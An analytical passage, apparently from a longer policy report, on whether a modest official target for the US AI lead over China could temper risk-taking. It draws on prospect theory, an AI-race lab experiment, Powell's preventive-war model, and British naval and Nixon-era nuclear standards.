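If a goal sets officials' reference point, a lower goal might make a government calmer and more cautious even if nothing about its rival changed. Prospect theory offers a way to estimate how large this effect could be.

### The same lead judged from two goals

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed a formula for the value people place on an outcome *x*, measured from their reference point:

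*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains (*x* ≥ 0)

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses (*x* < 0)

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so falling twelve months short of a goal feels less than twice as bad as falling six months short. The loss weight of 2.25 makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. A cautious one is certain to give it a six-month lead. A risky one, perhaps a near-total ban on chip sales that depends on allies joining in, has an even chance of giving it a twelve-month lead or none. Both produce an average lead of six months.

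Officials with a twelve-month reference point see the certain lead as a loss of six months, which has a value of −10.9 under the formula. The gamble gives them an even chance of no loss or a twelve-month loss, worth −20.0, so its value is −10.0 and they prefer the gamble. Officials with a six-month reference point value the certain lead at 0. For them, the gamble is an even chance of a six-month gain, worth 4.8, or a six-month loss, worth −10.9. Its value is −3.0, so they prefer the certain lead.

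| Reference point | Certain option | Value | Gamble with even chances | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | −10.9 | 12 months or none | −10.0 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0 | 12 months or none | −3.0 |
| 6 months | 3 months | −5.9 | 6 months or none | −5.4 |

In the last row, the lead has already fallen below a six-month floor. The officials were cautious when they had the full six months, but now they prefer an even chance of getting back to six over a guaranteed three. A modest goal therefore encourages caution only while the country is meeting it. A government that set its floor at its current lead could become reckless after a small setback, or even a pessimistic new estimate, so it would do better to set the floor some way below that lead.

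These values leave out another part of the theory, that people misjudge probabilities. Adjusting for this with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates would make the gamble look slightly better in every row but would not change any of the choices.

With a six-month reference point, officials would want at least a 69 percent chance of a twelve-month lead before giving up a certain six-month lead. With a twelve-month reference point, they would take the gamble at 46 percent, even though the average lead would then be only five and a half months. Most of this large difference comes from their reluctance to gamble when the reference point is six months. When it is twelve months, they are only weakly drawn to risk, and would turn down an even gamble if offered a certain lead of a little over six and a half months.

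### How goals affect people

The formula doesn't explain where reference points come from. Collins lists several candidates besides the status quo, including goals and what a person has recently been used to. The evidence for goals is fairly good. Heath, Larrick and Wu, whose sit-up example appeared earlier, argued in *Goals as Reference Points* that the value function could also explain older findings about how goals affect people.

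Marathon results show the effect outside the laboratory. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, found that finishing times bunch at round numbers, with more runners finishing just under four hours than just over. The published version covers 9,789,093 finishing times and attributes the bunching to planning and to changes in effort near the finish line.

*Round Numbers as Goals* describes similar behaviour among professional baseball players, who try to end the season with a batting average just above .300 rather than just below. Runners care about the four-hour mark without being told to. Officials might likewise treat a twelve-month AI lead as the proper standard, even if the government had formally adopted nine months.

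Runners and baseball players mostly respond to a goal by trying harder, which is different from gambling. The experiment in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* is closer to the choice between policies. Participants made a series of risky choices to reach a minimum total, and they came close to the mathematically best strategy. A version of prospect theory in which the reference point shifts with the distance to the goal described 63 percent of them better than the alternative model did.

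The result complicates the last row of the table. If a country needs six months to repair its power grid before an attacker can exploit a new model, and three months would be useless, it is sensible to gamble on getting six. Officials who take risks when their lead is below a floor may be loss averse, or they may actually need that much lead.

### How strong is loss aversion?

The 2.25 comes from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and guaranteed sums of money in three one-hour sessions. Each student was paid $25 regardless of their choices. The loss weight and the exponent are medians from that group.

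Later estimates of the loss weight are mostly lower than 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports that a review of 17 studies of financial gambles estimated it at 1.31, and a review of 33 studies of consumer choice estimated it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. A larger 2024 review by Brown and colleagues gave an estimate above those figures but below 2.25.

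In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes more sensitive to good outcomes than to bad ones, and argued that the status quo isn't always a neutral starting point.

The dispute matters more for some of the choices in the table than for others. With a twelve-month goal, every outcome of the two policies either falls short or exactly meets the goal, so the loss weight multiplies both values equally and can't change the choice. Diminishing sensitivity alone makes the gamble attractive. With a six-month goal, the caution comes entirely from loss aversion. If the loss weight were 1.31, officials would still choose the certain lead, but the gamble's value would rise from −3.0 to −0.8, and they would accept it once its chance of success reached 57 percent.

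Experience doesn't seem to remove these habits. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which experienced oil executives showed the same general pattern as the students, avoiding risk for likely gains and seeking it for likely losses, although the sums were hypothetical. In 2018, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues reported that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to such errors as other people when given decision tasks. Describing the same options as gains or as losses strongly affected the risks the politicians chose, and they stuck more firmly than ordinary citizens to a policy presented as the status quo. This makes it harder to argue that leaders are too experienced to be swayed by a reference point. But the politicians answered alone, while governments decide through meetings, staff papers and arguments between departments, which could correct individual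 errors or reinforce them.

### An AI race in the laboratory

One experiment closely resembles two countries racing to build AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

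Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had taken the most steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

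In the game, only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 of them made from the second round onwards. The average age was about 28, and 44 percent were South African.

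Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They had also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held up. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later.

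The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned additional analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, being one step behind would raise that to about 57 percent. The result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round.

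It also holds only in that situation. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that assumes the same effect in every situation finds no significant link between a player's position and Unsafe choices. The title therefore overstates the results.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. After a player chose Safe in a level race, their odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe (*p* = 0.002), enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. The researchers also built a model in which every player either always makes the same choice or copies the rival's last move. It reproduced the broad differences between the groups without any rule about being behind.

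Even the small effect of falling behind may not come from a feeling of loss. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk, collect the higher payment and perhaps catch up. A player in front had much more to lose. A calculating player with no emotions about the race would therefore take more risks when behind. In a real AI race, however, a loss of control could also harm the country that was behind.

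A laboratory game like this one can show that a pattern is possible among individuals under simple rules, but not how strongly governments react to a shrinking lead, since they have far more at stake and usually can't see whether a rival is cutting corners. Every player also had the same goal of finishing ahead to win the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether people with a more modest target would have played more safely.

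### Memories, voters and rivals

A government can announce a goal of a six-month lead, but its officials may still judge the present against the largest lead they remember. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal Bests as Reference Points*, found that people try harder when they are just short of their personal best and lose motivation once they have set a new one. If officials remember the American lead of twelve months or more that the Asia Society described, a six-month lead may feel like a loss whatever the current policy is.

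Memories can fade, though. Collins gives the example of a lottery winner, who will probably feel very different a year after the draw than a week after it, because the wealth has become normal. Similarly, an official who has spent two years with a six-month lead may stop comparing it with a twelve-month one. But getting used to a situation can also undermine a limited goal. If the lead stayed at ten months for several years, officials with a six-month goal might come to see ten as normal and a fall to eight as a loss.

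People may also use more than one reference point at once, as Higgins and colleagues suggest, so a new goal could matter even if officials still remembered the old lead. Suppose they judge the two policies against both a remembered twelve-month lead and a stated goal of six, and average the results. With the 1992 figures, they would choose the certain six months if they gave the goal more than about 22 percent of the weight. With a loss weight of 1.31, they would have to give it more than about 40 percent. On these assumptions, the goal could change their choice even if they gave the remembered lead equal weight.

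Other people's standards are harder for a government to influence. Voters, investors and opposition politicians can treat any Chinese success as a defeat, as many did when DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025. A president who replied that the country's lead was still two months above the minimum would probably sound complacent. Even the person who sets a goal may not stick to it, as David Sacks's alarm over Kimi K3 suggests.

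Rivalry may also encourage risk-taking for reasons that have little to do with loss. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found that rivalry increases risk-taking partly by making people focus on potential gains and partly through physical arousal. Aiming for a smaller lead would do little to change either if officials still saw China as the opponent to beat.

### When fear of decline is rational

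The political scientist Robert Powell offers a more fundamental reason to doubt that a new goal would help. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he explains why a state might attack a rising rival even if both sides know all the facts and neither makes a psychological error. Fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, so both would be better off with a deal. But the rising state can't bind itself to honour the deal once it is stronger, because no higher authority can enforce it.

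Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it and give the rest to the winner. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 70 percent chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 percent of 80, or 48. If it waits, the rising state could expect 56 from a war and will accept nothing less. That leaves 44 for the declining state, so it does better by fighting now.

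A permanent split of 50 each would suit both states today, since the rising state could expect only 32 from an immediate war. But next year it would demand 56, and the declining state knows this. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* similarly argues that the declining state would like a guarantee and the rising state would like to give one, but both know it would be worthless later.

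If the rising state's chance of winning were going to reach only 60 percent, it would demand 48 and leave 52, so the declining state would wait. In Powell's model, when both states care enough about the future, the declining one fights if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the value that war would destroy. With *d* at 0.2, the increase has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the value or more, no increase is large enough. That makes a deliberate nuclear war over AI very hard to justify in this model.

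Milder measures are easier to justify. Powell applies the same reasoning to other ways of sacrificing some value to secure an advantage before power shifts, including coups and laws that protect a policy from its future opponents. Export controls might work similarly. If a measure sacrificed only 2 percent of the value at stake and secured the advantage just as reliably, a shift of slightly more than two points would justify it.

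Powell's model requires a large and rapid shift, but a later dissertation, *Commitment and conflict*, concludes that slower shifts can also lead to preventive war if they persist. A lead that shrinks by a month or two every year might therefore be as worrying as a sudden breakthrough.

On this account, American officials worry about a shrinking lead because a stronger China could demand more and couldn't credibly promise restraint. Changing the official goal from the largest possible lead to a twelve-month lead would change neither fact. Better information might not reassure officials either. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain moved towards war as it became more certain about Hitler's aims.

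### Why a goal might still matter

In Powell's argument, the danger of a decline depends on how much bargaining power the rival gains, not how many months, so not every decline is dangerous. If the benefits of a lead level off, a fall from fifteen months to twelve may barely change what China could demand. A careful study of how much lead the country needs could then reassure perfectly rational officials. A bare announcement that twelve months was enough would not, because it would give them no new evidence.

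Loss aversion could also influence officials alongside the rational motive. In the example above, a shift of 20 points is too small to justify fighting, but officials distressed at losing their old position might fight anyway, or accept too much harm from export controls that slow the rival only slightly. A limited goal could help in such cases, but not when the shift is large enough to worry a calm government.

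A ceiling could also matter by changing what the government did. If the United States stopped trying to widen its lead once it reached eighteen months, China might expect a smaller shift in power and have less reason to act before that shift was complete. This effect wouldn't depend on how American leaders felt, but China would have to believe the ceiling was real.

### Telling the explanations apart

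The two explanations make different predictions, but most real events fit both. When a lead shrinks, a country usually moves further from its goal and has more reason to fear its rival's future strength. Sullivan's change of goal in 2022 doesn't show which explanation is right, because the military importance of advanced chips could by itself explain the controls that followed.

An experiment could hold the rival's prospects constant by giving officials the same briefing, in which the United States is nine months ahead and will probably stay there. Half would learn that the official goal was a six-month lead and half that it was twelve months, and all would then choose between safe and risky policies. The twelve-month group should take more risks if the goal sets the reference point, but the groups should choose alike if only the balance of power matters. The briefing would have to make clear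 that the goal came from something like an old budget agreement, or participants might reasonably take the higher figure as a sign that experts thought a long lead was necessary.

The opposite experiment would keep the goal at six months and the current lead at nine, and change only the forecast. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, describe the rational argument in terms of what leaders expect their adversaries to become. Officials who reason this way should want stronger measures if they expect the lead to vanish within two years, even though it is still above the goal. If the sense of loss depends only on the current lead and the goal, the forecast should make little difference. This experiment would be less decisive, because officials might already feel an expected loss as a real one.

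A third version could describe a Chinese promise of restraint and vary whether anyone could enforce it. An enforceable promise should remove much of the fear that Powell describes. If officials still wanted to take risky measures to get back to a twelve-month lead, that would be evidence that they were treating it as a reference point, provided they had no other use for the extra lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han's game would also need only small changes to test this. Researchers could tell some pairs that finishing level was a good result and others that finishing two steps ahead was, while keeping the payments the same. They could also make the setback hit both players, so that a player who was behind would have something to lose by taking risks. If players with the higher target still chose Unsafe more often, the stated goal would be the most likely cause.

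Government records could provide evidence from higher-stakes situations. The most useful cases would be those in which a government changed its standard while its rival kept building at the same speed, as may have happened with some naval and nuclear standards. Historians could check whether officials' alarm rose when an estimate crossed the official figure or followed forecasts of the rival's strength. A sudden rise in alarm at the official figure would be hard to explain by power alone, unless the figure marked a real military threshold.

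## What happened when states set a standard short of the maximum

Governments have several times set military standards short of the maximum. Britain measured its navy against its two strongest rivals and later against Germany alone. Five naval powers fixed the relative sizes of their battle fleets by treaty in 1922, and in 1969 the Nixon administration replaced the goal of nuclear superiority with "strategic sufficiency". Rivals kept building under all of these standards, so historians can see whether officials became alarmed when their own forces fell below the standard or when they expected a rival to grow stronger.

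### Britain's two-power standard

In March 1888 Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the navy's superiority was "undoubted" and would grow every year if spending stayed the same, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. Hansard also shows that he asked a year later for up to £21.5 million for new warships. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 paid for seventy ships, including ten battleships.

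Hamilton justified the expense with the two-power standard, which required the British fleet to be at least as strong as the next two largest combined. In Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, he said the programme would achieve this by 1894. Hansard also records a critic of the bill quoting Hamilton's recent speeches about Britain's growing superiority back at him. Britain already had the strongest navy, but the new standard made its comfortable lead look inadequate. Fear that France and Russia would act together had also grown, so the standard may have been as much a justification for the ships as a cause.

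The standard set a minimum that rose whenever the rivals built more ships. In December 1893 Hamilton, by then in opposition, moved that Britain should make "a considerable addition" to the navy at once (Hansard). Within months the Liberal government adopted a large new naval programme, and Prime Minister William Gladstone, who opposed it, resigned.

Germany then began to build a battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried many more heavy guns. Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new type made all previous designs obsolete and so eliminated Britain's advantage. Britain still had far more battleships than Germany, but politicians now compared the two fleets by their Dreadnoughts, and Britain had only a short head start in those.

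### The scare of 1909

In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. One member called this the most extraordinary admission a naval minister had ever made, according to Hansard (1910). The Spectator (1909) explained that Germany had ordered four battleships ahead of schedule and might have seventeen Dreadnoughts by April 1912 instead of thirteen. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, calculated that Germany could have thirteen by December 1910, when Britain would have ten. The Spectator reported that he questioned whether Britain was keeping even a one-power standard in these ships, let alone a two-power standard.

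The navy had asked for six new battleships, and ministers who wanted to save money thought four were enough. The public campaigned for eight with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government put four in its estimates, with four more to follow if necessary, and in the end ordered all eight.

The forecasts were badly wrong. Britain did have ten Dreadnoughts in December 1910, but Germany had five. In April 1912 Germany had nine.

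The scare suggests that the official standard had little influence on when people became alarmed. Britain could have lost its two-power margin in Dreadnoughts while remaining well ahead of Germany, but Parliament feared falling behind Germany itself. This fits Powell's account, in which states fear a rival's future strength, better than the idea that officials feel a loss when they miss a stated goal.

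### Sixteen to ten

Winston Churchill, who had argued for four ships in 1909, took charge of the navy in 1911 and replaced the two-power standard in March 1912. He explained in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912–13* (1912) that the standard had made sense when the next two largest navies belonged to France and Russia, which might have fought Britain together. By 1912, the main danger was a single strong navy close to British shores. If Germany had ten battleships and the next European power had four, a two-power standard confined to Europe would require only fourteen British ships, which Churchill would have considered too few. Including the United States would raise the number, but Britain did not expect to fight Germany and the United States at once.

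His new standard was 60 percent superiority over Germany in Dreadnoughts, or sixteen to ten. He did not consider that ratio enough for the whole navy. Britain could accept it for the time being because it had many more older battleships than Germany, and he expected to raise the ratio as those ships lost their value.

Churchill also argued that in wartime, fleets should be compared by subtraction. If fleets of sixteen and ten lost ships one for one, the larger would have six left when the smaller had none. A ratio well short of the maximum could therefore be enough to win.

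Unlike Hamilton's standard, Churchill's limited British shipbuilding as well as requiring it. He thought it "wrong and wasteful" to build a ship before the navy needed it, and he published how many ships Britain would lay down in response to different German decisions.

| German Dreadnoughts begun over six years | British Dreadnoughts begun | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (existing German law) | 21 | 1.75 |
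| 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

Britain would answer each ship added to the German programme with two, so building more would leave Germany further behind in numbers. Churchill also offered to cancel five British ships if Germany built none of the three he expected it to begin in 1913. This would save Germany £6 million to £7 million, and neither country would have to negotiate or sign anything.

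Two months later Germany passed a law enlarging its fleet, and it never accepted this "naval holiday". A. J. P. Taylor thought probably only Churchill took the offer seriously, but the International Churchill Society (2015) points out that the German ambassador in London reported it as a sincere and workable proposal.

The ratio itself had more success. Churchill confirmed in February 1913 that Britain would have its 60 percent margin in completed Dreadnoughts at the end of March (Hansard (1913)). That month Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy, told a committee of the German parliament that he could accept sixteen to ten. Germany was by then spending more on its army, which probably influenced him at least as much as Churchill's ratio did. The two countries came close to agreeing on a ratio without a treaty, but they went to war the next year.

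### The Washington ratios

After the First World War, Britain lowered its standard again. An imperial conference decided in 1921 that the British navy should be at least as strong as any other, which in practice meant matching the United States Navy.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 made that equality legally binding. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. The treaty applied the same 5:5:3 ratio to aircraft carriers. It also stopped most building of capital ships for ten years, and the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of them.

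The United States had the industry to outbuild both Britain and Japan, although Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The American decision to accept naval equality with Britain is therefore a fairly good example of a country settling for less than it could have had.

Many Japanese naval officers objected to 60 percent and wanted 70. They expected to fight the American fleet after it had crossed the Pacific, and believed that an attacker needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. With 70 percent of the American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times as large as its own, which it might defeat, rather than the 1.67 times it would face with 60 percent. American planners wanted to be able to win the same battle, so any ratio that satisfied one navy would worry the other.

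Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, accepted 60 percent because he thought Japan would do even worse in an unrestricted race. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder. American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew they would give way.

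The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the naval powers soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It gave Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Japan's combined allowance was 69.75 percent of the American total, almost exactly what the Japanese navy had asked for.

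Despite the concession, the treaty's opponents in Japan accused the government of overruling the navy, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Once free of the limits, it began building battleships nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

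The 70 percent figure is the best evidence in these cases that a number can become a reference point. Japanese officers treated 60 percent as a defeat, although it was probably better than they could have got by competing. But the 70 percent figure also came from a calculation about how to win a war, and the dispute over the ratio was only one reason Japan left the naval treaties. By the 1930s it also wanted to expand in China without American interference.

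### Why Nixon gave up superiority

The United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1949 but stayed well ahead of the Soviet Union for many years. Politicians of both parties supported superiority, and Richard Nixon promised in his 1968 campaign to restore it. When he took office, he learned that the Soviet Union had reached rough parity, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on the period.

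A week after Nixon's inauguration, a reporter asked him what superiority meant when each side could already destroy the other. In *The President's News Conference*, Nixon (1969) said that superiority could leave the rival in an inferior position and so give "great impetus" to its arms race. He also disliked the word "parity", because he thought wars usually occur when each side believes it can win. He preferred "sufficiency", a term his adviser Henry Kissinger had suggested, but said it would also meet his guideline on superiority, which made the term ambiguous from the start.

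The military briefings that February were discouraging. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (Poole 2013), an official history, describes one estimating that 58 to 87 percent of the Soviet population would survive a nuclear war, compared with 31 to 64 percent of Americans, because Soviet warheads were more powerful and Americans lived closer together.

Kissinger then presented the National Security Council with five options, ranging from "dominance" to "minor deterrence". He warned that it would be hard to regain the old five-to-one superiority. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, called dominance "damn near impossible", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*. To achieve it, the United States would have to destroy Soviet submarines it could not find, or build missile defences that the Soviet Union could overcome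 at low cost by adding warheads.

### The four criteria

On 24 June 1969 Nixon adopted a definition of sufficiency in National Security Decision Memorandum 16. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) required the United States to:

- keep enough weapons that could survive a surprise attack and strike back to deter the Soviet Union from launching one;
- give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
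- prevent the Soviet Union from being able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer;
- build defences that would limit the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch.

The first criterion resembles a capability standard, since the United States could meet it regardless of how the two arsenals compared in size. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had used a similar test. He wanted enough surviving weapons to kill about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

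The third criterion is relative, so a country could be certain of destroying its enemy in retaliation and still fail it by suffering greater losses. With roughly 200 million people in the United States and 240 million in the Soviet Union, the percentages in the February briefing imply 72 to 138 million American deaths and 31 to 101 million Soviet deaths. On those figures, the United States was probably failing the third criterion when Nixon adopted it, unless "significantly" allowed for a very large gap.

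The United States could pass the relative test by protecting more Americans or by preparing to kill more Soviet citizens. The fourth criterion required only defences against small attacks, and Packard had explained why larger defences would not work, so the relative test could have justified more offensive weapons. But both countries could pass it at once if each expected to suffer about as much as the other.

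The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, wanted a fifth criterion, the ability to ensure "relatively favorable outcomes if deterrence fails", but the administration left it out. Poole reports that Kissinger saw the criteria as the basis for arms talks with the Soviet Union, and two rivals cannot both expect to come out ahead. The Chiefs proposed the fifth criterion again in each of the next two years without success.

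Nixon also had doubts. Six days before adopting the definition, he told his advisers that the four criteria seemed to add up to massive retaliation, the 1950s policy of threatening all-out nuclear attack. "This isn't adequate," he said, and asked for further study.

### Did anyone think the word meant something?

When asked to explain sufficiency, Packard said it was "a good word to use in a speech" and otherwise meant nothing. Michael Krepon quotes him in *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) and thinks the administration chose the term to placate supporters of superiority while it negotiated with Moscow, which would never have accepted American superiority in a treaty.

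*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80* (Pry, 2010) gives almost the opposite explanation. In Pry's account, Nixon still wanted stronger forces but faced a Democratic Congress that disliked arms racing, so he and Kissinger chose a modest word to help win support for new weapons. The two explanations are compatible, because a vague term could reassure conservatives that the country would stay strong and liberals that it would stop racing.

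At a Senate hearing in 1970, McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, complained that the Nixon administration had not told Congress its criteria for sufficiency. The memorandum containing them was top secret, although the press had reported some of its contents. Bundy feared that the criteria could become "protective umbrellas for unchecked strategic expansionism". Congress was then debating missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the administration defended these weapons as part of sufficiency.

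Poole judges the new standard by whether it changed what the United States built. He finds that Nixon continued the previous administration's programmes without significant change, and concludes that the new strategy cannot have been very different from the old one.

Nixon expanded on the idea in February 1971 in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, part of a report to Congress. American forces, he wrote, had to be strong enough to protect the country and its allies from coercion, but should give Moscow no reason to see them as preparation for a disarming attack. He argued that small numerical advantages now had little military value, and that pursuing large ones would start an arms race that would be "pointless" because each side would spend to restore the balance.

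The Soviet build-up had continued under the new standard. By then the Soviet Union had 1,440 land-based intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, according to Time's *Nixon's World*. The United States led in submarine-launched missiles by 656 to 350, but Time expected the Soviet Union to catch up within three years.

### SALT and the demand for equality

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

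The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with about 1,700. An administration committed to superiority would have found such an agreement hard to sign. Because his standard was sufficiency, Nixon could argue that the imbalance did little harm, since American missiles were more accurate and increasingly carried several warheads each. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands over the following decade, much as navies had turned to cruisers after 1922.

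Senator Henry Jackson thought the unequal numbers set a dangerous precedent. In September 1972 Congress adopted his amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. In 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to a combined total of 2,400 missiles and bombers.

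Jackson's rule was much simpler than Nixon's. Anyone could compare two ceilings in a treaty, but judging whether the Soviet Union had an incentive to strike first required secret information and a theory of how Soviet leaders thought. Nixon's four criteria contained no numbers, so a numerical rule could easily replace them in public debate.

At a news conference in Moscow in July 1974, Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" and wondered what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons. Five years later he told the Senate that he regretted the remark, which he blamed on fatigue. He warned that if the United States alone dropped out of the race, a younger generation of Soviet leaders would probably find a use for superiority. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024) reprints both statements from a 1982 book by Keith Payne.

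### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s the main complaint was about accuracy. The Soviet Union had deployed large new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, each carrying several warheads. Critics, many of them in the Committee on the Present Danger, warned of a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s during which a surprise attack could destroy most American land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had about 300 SS-18s. Each could carry up to ten warheads, so a little over 200 of them could aim two warheads at every one of the 1,054 American silos.

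In the critics' scenario, an American president would have only submarines and surviving bombers left. Submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to hit hardened military targets, so the president would have to either give in or attack Soviet cities and invite the destruction of American ones. Pry describes a 1972 hearing at which Jackson put this problem to a witness, who called it "an intolerable situation". Nixon had already said in his 1971 report that a threat to the land-based missiles would be unacceptable.

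The criteria could not settle whether the country still had enough. It met the first because its submarines alone could devastate the Soviet Union, but whether it met the second depended on whether Soviet leaders would believe that a president might give in.

In 1980 the Republican Party promised in its platform to close the gap with the Soviet Union and ultimately reach "military superiority". Ronald Reagan won the election that November, eleven years after Nixon adopted sufficiency.

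Superiority did not last long as a guide to planning either. Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to decide what to do about the vulnerable missiles. In its 1983 report, which NIPP also excerpts, the commission said that planners should assess the country's missiles, bombers and submarines together. If Soviet warheads hit bomber bases and missile silos at the same time, most of the bombers on alert would already have escaped, because the launches against the silos would have given them warning. If the warheads hit the bases first, the United States could launch its land-based missiles before the silos were hit. The commission still wanted the ability to destroy hardened Soviet targets, because it thought a one-sided Soviet advantage there would be dangerous. But it made stability the main objective for both new weapons and arms control.

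### Two readings of sufficiency

The standard may have made the 1972 agreements possible. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger told Nixon before the June 1969 meeting that endorsing the criteria was important because they would provide clear guidelines for the talks. The administration rejected the Chiefs' fifth criterion partly for the same reason. Nixon then accepted a freeze that left the United States with fewer launchers than the Soviet Union.

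On the other reading, Nixon merely renamed a parity that the United States could no longer avoid. The Soviet Union had caught up, dominance looked nearly impossible, and the weapons programmes stayed the same. President Lyndon Johnson had been ready to open arms talks in 1968, before anyone in the White House spoke of sufficiency, and put them off only because the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia.

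The second reading better explains why the goal changed. Parity would probably have led to some agreement whatever the goal was called. But the wording still mattered at home, because Nixon had campaigned on superiority and had to persuade his own supporters to accept less. Sufficiency gave him a respectable argument for the unequal freeze. Congress accepted that argument and approved the agreement, although Jackson's amendment made it hard for any later president to use the argument again.

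### What the cases can show about AI

Most of these states set their standards after the maximum had become impractical. Churchill dropped the two-power standard when it no longer fitted Britain's rivals, and Nixon gave up superiority when his advisers doubted he could regain it. If such governments behaved with restraint, their lack of alternatives may explain it better than their standards do. Hamilton had more freedom in 1889, but he used his standard to justify a larger fleet. The United States had some freedom in 1921 and accepted a limit, but the limit was part of a treaty that also bound its rivals.

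None of the three histories therefore includes a country that was well ahead, announced a ceiling on its own, and stuck to it while others caught up. They can't show how China would respond if the United States decided an eighteen-month lead in AI was enough. Churchill's naval holiday is the nearest precedent for restraint without a treaty, but he made it conditional on Germany stopping too.

The histories are more useful for understanding how a standard can fail. The Dreadnought made Britain's large stock of older battleships a much less useful measure of its lead, and missiles with several warheads made counts of launchers less useful in the same way. A target that measured an AI lead in chip generations would have a similar weakness, because a rival could make up for older chips by using more of them. Battleships took two or three years to build and then served for decades, so governments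 had time to notice that they were counting the wrong thing. An American government with a target for AI would have to check its unit of measurement much more often.

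## Can the lead be measured well enough to serve as a target?

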